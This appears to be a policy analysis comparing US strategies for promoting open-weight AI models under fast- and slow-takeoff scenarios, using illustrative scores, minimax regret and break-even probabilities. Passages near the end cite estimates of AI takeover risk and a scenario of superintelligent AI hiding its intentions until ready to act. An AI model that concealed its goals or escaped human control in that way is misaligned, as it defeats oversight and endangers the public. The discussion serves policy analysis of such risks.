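*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, October 9, 2026) explains why lab researchers might reasonably expect more. Much of AI engineering can be scored clearly, for example by how many tokens a chip can process per second, and agents are very good at improving those scores. Lambert expects models to be superhuman at this kind of engineering in a few years, and thinks research on the architecture and data of today's class of models could be automated in two or three. Costs would fall fast and AI would spread through the economy. But the models would not be "dramatically different in nature," and they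 might not become superhuman in economically valuable ways outside math and coding.

The METR assessment, which came out after these essays, is weaker evidence against Lambert than it first appears, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where he expects AI to speed things up. It bears more directly on his claim about bottlenecks, since METR looked for them and found none that would obviously slow progress within a year. Amdahl's law also gives him less support if the share of work that agents can do keeps growing, since at 99% it allows up to a hundredfold speedup. So the disagreement is about whether AI will learn to choose good experiments as well as run them. IFP describes one trial, on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses and achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar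 time. But the trial covered only one problem, with a measurable result, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

Lambert's campaign for open models would be easier to defend if he is right to doubt a fast takeoff. People at closed labs who predict one also have a stake in the question, and he suspects that San Francisco's AI culture amplifies their fears. He says that fundamental breakthroughs that came from AI's own imagination would change his mind.

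Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that each claim of the fast-takeoff view combines a direction of change with a speed. Richard Ngo, whom Lambert quotes, does not expect superintelligence within eight years but thinks events will move so fast that the people who predicted it will seem to have been right. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, disagreed about how likely rapid automation was, but the workshop's report called it a potential source of "major strategic surprise."

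On current evidence, AI is clearly speeding up AI research in at least one leading lab, and a fast takeoff within a few years is a serious possibility but not an established trend. Even Lambert's forecast would complicate a policy of releasing everything. If AI can automate much of the research on today's models by 2029, someone will have to decide whether to publish a model that can do it.

### What to watch for

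Several observations would help a government tell a fast takeoff from rapid but gradual progress.

| What a fast takeoff would look like | Evidence so far in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Closed models pull away from open ones in the length of task they can complete | Mozilla's estimate of the gap was 1.74 times in September, with open models improving faster |
| Independent benchmarks show faster progress at several labs | Epoch AI saw no speedup as of August; METR estimated 1.4 times with all developers included |
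| AI agents choose research directions and need less help | At OpenAI, planning was a tiny share of agents' output and most longer tasks needed help |
| Labs move chips from customers to their own research | Anthropic has published a first snapshot of how it divides its computing power |
| Labs keep their best models private for longer | Labs use unreleased models internally, but outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead they are |

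None of these signs would be conclusive alone. A lab might hold back a model because it was dangerous or expensive to run, or because the lab feared distillation. Benchmark scores might rise faster because developers had learned to train for them. But if labs held back their best models, gave their own researchers more of the chips and reported that agents were planning the research, all three together would be hard to explain without a takeoff.

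In Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain suggested an earlier sign. Teams inside a lab track how much computing their new methods save, and those savings could start growing abnormally fast before any finished model showed the result. In September, he didn't think the labs' published data were strong evidence of an imminent takeoff.

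A growing lag in months between open and closed models would be one of the later signs of a fast takeoff. Suppose closed labs cut the doubling time for the length of tasks their models can complete from 5.5 months to two, while open developers continue at the old pace, 4.4 months behind. The measured lag wouldn't change for the next 4.4 months, because open models would still be reaching levels that closed models had passed before the speedup. Over the same period, closed models would go from completing tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can to tasks 4.6 times as long. A government should therefore watch the gap in capability, which would start widening months before the lag did.

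Even the gap in capability covers only models that outsiders can test. Earlier signs of a fast takeoff would appear inside the labs, and companies decide how much to share. OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk staff. Washington can't count on the same openness from Moonshot or DeepSeek, so IFP recommends that intelligence agencies collect and analyze more information about AI development abroad.

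## Comparing the three policies across takeoff scenarios

Washington can't wait for clear signs of a fast takeoff before choosing a policy, because doing nothing in the meantime means not promoting open models. General advice about acting under uncertainty helps only a little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), distinguishes policies that are useful on any timeline, such as hiring officials who can evaluate AI systems, from those that make sense only on some timelines. It recommends continuing to support domestic AI research regardless of the forecasts, but basing security policies on the shorter plausible timelines. These two recommendations conflict for a strong open model, because promoting one is both research support and a security decision.

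A worked example can show what the choice depends on. It compares a slow takeoff with two kinds of fast takeoff:

- **Fast takeoff, recognized in time:** Officials understand what is happening before AI can automate most AI research. They tighten chip controls, get labs to guard against theft and help defenders prepare.
- **Fast takeoff, unrecognized:** Officials find out too late to do any of this.

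The table scores each policy from 0 to 100 by how well the United States fares. The scores are illustrations, not estimates, and readers who disagree can substitute their own. A 10-point difference counts the same anywhere on the scale. For now, the comparison assumes that the government keeps the same policy throughout.

| Policy | Slow takeoff | Fast, recognized | Fast, unrecognized |
|---|---|---|---|
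| Unrestricted promotion | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Capped release | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| No promotion | 30 | 75 | 50 |

Unrestricted promotion scores 90 in a slow takeoff because American models spread widely and rivals gain at most a few months from them. It scores 30 in a recognized fast takeoff because rivals can use the weights to speed up their own research, although a chip shortage limits them. It scores 0 in an unrecognized fast takeoff because an American company publishes a model that can automate AI research and nobody has prepared for the consequences.

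Capped release scores 70 in a slow takeoff because useful small and medium-sized models win many users, but some developers choose a stronger Chinese model. It also scores 70 in a recognized fast takeoff because the models that could automate research stay closed and the weaker ones give rivals only a little help. It scores 40 in an unrecognized fast takeoff because testers may miss a dangerous ability and labs haven't improved their security.

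The no-promotion policy scores 30 in a slow takeoff because most foreign developers build on Chinese models, though a few American companies still publish their own. It scores 75 in a recognized fast takeoff because the government has put its effort into closed models and protects their lead. It scores 50 in an unrecognized fast takeoff because the government hasn't funded a dangerous release, but a company could still publish a dangerous model or have one stolen.

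### The cost of a wrong forecast

Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, defines regret as the difference between the best result available in a scenario and the result the chosen action produced:

*regret* = *best score in the scenario* − *the policy's score*

The minimax regret rule, which Savage introduced in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. It is meant for people who can't say how likely each scenario is.

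| Policy | Slow takeoff | Fast, recognized | Fast, unrecognized | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted promotion | 0 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Capped release | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| No promotion | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Capped release isn't the best policy in any of the three scenarios, but it has the smallest maximum regret. It is never more than 20 points behind the best policy, while each of the others does very badly when the forecast behind it is wrong. Capped release also has the highest worst-case score (40, against 30 for no promotion and 0 for unrestricted promotion), so a government that cared only about avoiding the worst result would choose it too.

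Officials may not feel all these regrets equally. Bonanno assumes that people regret a choice only when they know another would have turned out better, and cites experiments in which people tended to prefer options that spared them from finding out. Everyone will know if a rival uses American weights to catch up, but if startups in Brazil build on Qwen because Washington didn't promote an alternative, nobody can be sure what a promotion program would have achieved. Sarma and colleagues describe the same imbalance in AI policy generally, where the harm from too little preparation is easier to see than the diffuse harm from too much caution. Officials who want to avoid blame might therefore favor no promotion, even though its maximum regret is the highest of the three policies.

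### How likely a fast takeoff has to be

Minimax regret gives a scenario the same weight whether its chance is 1% or 99%. A government with some idea of the odds can calculate expected scores instead. Let *p* be the total chance of a fast takeoff, and suppose that Washington is as likely to recognize one in time as to miss it. The average score in a fast takeoff is then 15 for unrestricted promotion, 55 for capped release and 62.5 for no promotion. The expected scores are:

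- unrestricted promotion: 90(1 − *p*) + 15*p* = 90 − 75*p*
- capped release: 70(1 − *p*) + 55*p* = 70 − 15*p*
- no promotion: 30(1 − *p*) + 62.5*p* = 30 + 32.5*p*

Unrestricted promotion and capped release have equal expected scores when 20 = 60*p*, or *p* = 33%. Capped release and no promotion have equal expected scores when 40 = 47.5*p*, or *p* = 84%. Unrestricted promotion has the highest expected score when *p* is below 33%, capped release when it is between 33% and 84%, and no promotion when it is above 84%.

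| Chance of a fast takeoff | Unrestricted promotion | Capped release | No promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75 | 67 | 36.5 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 62.5 | 46.3 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 56.5 | 59.3 |

The break-even points come from a simple ratio. If one policy is better by *G* points in a slow takeoff and another is better by *L* points in a fast one, they are equal at

*p* = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Unrestricted promotion does 20 points better than capped release in a slow takeoff and 40 points worse in a fast one, so the two policies break even when the chance of a fast takeoff is one in three. This threshold is below one half because the loss in a fast takeoff is twice the gain in a slow one.

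The assumption that Washington has an even chance of recognizing a fast takeoff makes little difference. Capped release beats unrestricted promotion by 40 points in both fast scenarios, so the two policies break even at a 33% chance of a fast takeoff, regardless of how likely Washington is to recognize one. The upper break-even point rises only from 80% if Washington is sure to miss a fast takeoff to 89% if it is sure to recognize one.

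Someone convinced by Lambert's doubts about a fast takeoff might put *p* at 15% and reasonably prefer unrestricted promotion. Someone who gives more weight to METR's findings about Anthropic might put *p* at 50% and prefer a cap. The two could still agree about the benefits of open models.

### Changing the scores

The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the results. It lists regrets in the order unrestricted promotion, capped release, no promotion.

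| Assumption | Unrestricted promotion best | Capped release best | No promotion best | Largest regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Below 33% | 33–84% | Above 84% | 50, 20, 60 |
| Capped models win few users | Below 56% | 56–57% | Above 57% | 50, 50, 60 |
| China soon releases equal models | Below 73% | Above 73% | Never | 10, 20, 60 |
| Adoption matters less | Below 20% | 20–73% | Above 73% | 50, 10, 30 |

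If developers mostly ignore capped models, capped release might score 40 in a slow takeoff instead of 70. Its expected score would then be 40 + 15*p*. It would be the best policy only in a tiny range of *p*, and would lead there by less than a quarter of a point, so in practice the government would be choosing between the other two policies.

The collapse is sudden, though, since capped release would still be best from 50% to 73% with a slow-takeoff score of 50. gpt-oss-120b won a great many users without being the strongest open model, which suggests that 40 is too low for small and medium-sized models. A score of 40 may be about right for very large models, whose users switch quickly to whichever is best.

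This case also shows a weakness of minimax regret. As *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities* points out, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others the rule selects. Here unrestricted promotion and capped release tie, each with a largest regret of 50. If Congress ruled out the no-promotion policy, the largest regret of unrestricted promotion would fall to 40 and the rule would select it, although neither policy had changed. With the original scores, the rule selects capped release whichever other policy the government rules out.

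**China soon releases equal models.** Keeping an American model closed protects much less if a Chinese lab is about to publish one just as good. Suppose unrestricted promotion still scores 30 and 0 in the fast scenarios, while the other two policies both fall to 35 and 10. Closing the strongest models then raises the score in a fast takeoff by only 5 to 10 points. The expected scores are 90 − 75*p* for unrestricted promotion, 70 − 47.5*p* for capped release and 30 − 7.5*p* for no promotion. Capped release scores higher than unrestricted promotion when *p* exceeds 20/27.5, or about 73%, and no promotion matches capped release only when *p* is 100%.

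Unrestricted promotion now also has the lowest maximum regret, at 10 points. Its own scores are unchanged, so it is no safer than before. Its regret fell because the alternatives became worse. A policy with low regret can still end in disaster if every alternative would too.

Commey works out when restriction still makes sense after a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Releasing a model with safeguards is better if

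*benefits* + *reduction in harm from better defense* − *added misuse* > *discount rate* × *irreversible loss*

where everything on the left is measured per year. At the illustrative discount rate of 0.35 that Commey uses, an irreversible loss of 100 points would justify keeping the model closed only if release brought a net gain of less than 35 points a year. That loss may still be large, because criminals who couldn't get the state's substitute could download the American model.

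The scores also depend heavily on how soon a Chinese release would follow. If AI research is moving ten times as fast as before, a three-month gap would still allow 30 months of progress at the old pace, and the original scores might be more accurate. The recent decisions by MiniMax and DeepSeek to delay releasing their most advanced weights are also evidence for the original scores.

**Adoption matters less.** The original scores may overrate open models, since there is little evidence so far that wide adoption brings a country lasting influence. Suppose that, in a slow takeoff, capped release scores 80 and no promotion scores 60, because the United States loses less when developers choose Qwen. Capped release then overtakes unrestricted promotion when the chance of a fast takeoff is only 20%, and its largest regret falls to 10. No promotion also becomes more attractive, but it comes out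 ahead only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 73%.

Two governments could agree on the odds of a fast takeoff and still be right to choose different policies. If both put the odds at 50%, capped release is best with the original scores, but unrestricted promotion is best if capped models win few users or China soon releases equal ones. A better forecast of takeoff speed wouldn't settle either question, but a government could learn something about demand for capped models by supporting a few and seeing who uses them.

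Commey's model illustrates the risk of drawing too much from such calculations. It varies how fast rivals find substitutes, but not how fast AI improves. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6%, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs and aren't probabilities. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% with wider ranges and fell to 7.7% with narrower ones. The assumed benefits of openness affected the ranking at least as much as how fast rivals found substitutes.

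### Catastrophes

A scale from 0 to 100 can't represent an outcome hundreds of times worse than losing developers to Qwen. If unrestricted promotion scored −1,000 instead of 0 in an unrecognized fast takeoff, capped release would overtake it once the chance of a fast takeoff reached 4%, rather than 33%.

But a cap can fail too. If capped release also scored −200 in that scenario, it would be best only between about 5% and 24%. No promotion would be best above that and would have the smallest maximum regret. Even rare testing failures could produce an average of −200, for example with a 98% chance of the original 40 points and a 2% chance of −12,000. The case for capped release over no promotion therefore depends heavily on the unknown probability that the tests miss something catastrophic.

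*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a 2025 essay, estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of that average comes from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic about as deadly as COVID-19. A government that judged its policy by the first five years would probably see no such pandemic and conclude that the releases had been safe.

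Even so, the essay concludes that such releases would probably do more good than harm. It puts the chance of an AI takeover, in which humans lose control to AI systems, at roughly 30%. Open weights could reduce that risk by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. The essay only sketches this argument, and the size of the benefit is mostly a personal judgment. Still, the argument shows that concern about catastrophe doesn't always favor keeping models closed. The conclusion changes once models can speed up algorithmic progress by perhaps 1.5 times, the same speedup used as the example limit for capped release.

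A policy's score should also cover every model it would lead the government to support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that releases can add up to a large risk even when each one seems acceptable.

### Policies that affect the odds

The calculations so far use the same *p* for all three policies, but the choice of policy could affect how fast AI improves. Ball and Lambert both think open models slow AI development by discouraging investment. At a 35% chance of a fast takeoff, capped release leads unrestricted promotion by one point, 64.75 to 63.75. If unrestricted promotion cut that chance to 30%, its expected score would rise to 67.5, above capped release's 64.75.

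Openness could also make it harder for developers to pause for safety. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good but worried about its effects close to the arrival of advanced AI. If openness keeps competitors evenly matched, a developer that pauses may lose the race, so the winner is more likely to be one that didn't pause. Bostrom was writing mainly about code and research ideas. Weights published without a training recipe help competitors less, unless the model can do the research itself.

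### Changing policy midway

Governments don't have to keep the same policy for the whole takeoff, and they can loosen a cap more easily than they can impose one later. Suppose the government starts with capped release and raises the limit after a few years of gradual progress. If this wins back half of the adoption that capped release loses relative to unrestricted promotion, capped release scores 80 in a slow takeoff. Its largest regret falls from 20 to 10, and it is the best policy from 20% to 87%. The improvement would be smaller if early adoption compounds.

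The government could also start with unrestricted promotion and impose a cap if it recognizes a fast takeoff. This might raise the score for a recognized fast takeoff from 30 to 55, since the most dangerous models would stay closed. Unrestricted promotion would then be best up to 42% instead of 33%. But its largest regret would still be 50, because a government that doesn't recognize the takeoff never imposes the cap.

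*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety advocates should wait until something goes wrong before demanding a ban on open weights. It reasons that governments hate to prepare for threats but respond forcefully once one has done damage, so demanding a ban now would waste the advocates' influence. The essay predicts that criminals will cause billions of dollars in hacking damage and that the government will ban open weights soon afterward, well before anything worse happens. It makes an exception for superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to act. It also concedes that AI could improve so fast that no small biological attack comes before a huge one.

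That concession matters most in an unrecognized fast takeoff. The incident that alerts the US government might involve weights that an American company has already published, and a ban would stop only future releases. Waiting for an incident works better under capped release, because the models already in circulation would be weaker.

Deciding in advance what should prompt a change is also difficult. Sarma and colleagues are skeptical of automatic tripwires because AI has already passed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and no dramatic policy response followed. Commey suggests events that should prompt a review of a release decision without determining its outcome, including new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs and a failure to deploy promised protections. In this example, what foreign labs release could justify a change in either direction. An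 American cap on the ability to automate AI research would protect much less than before if a Chinese lab published a model with that ability, and more if Chinese labs stopped publishing their best models.
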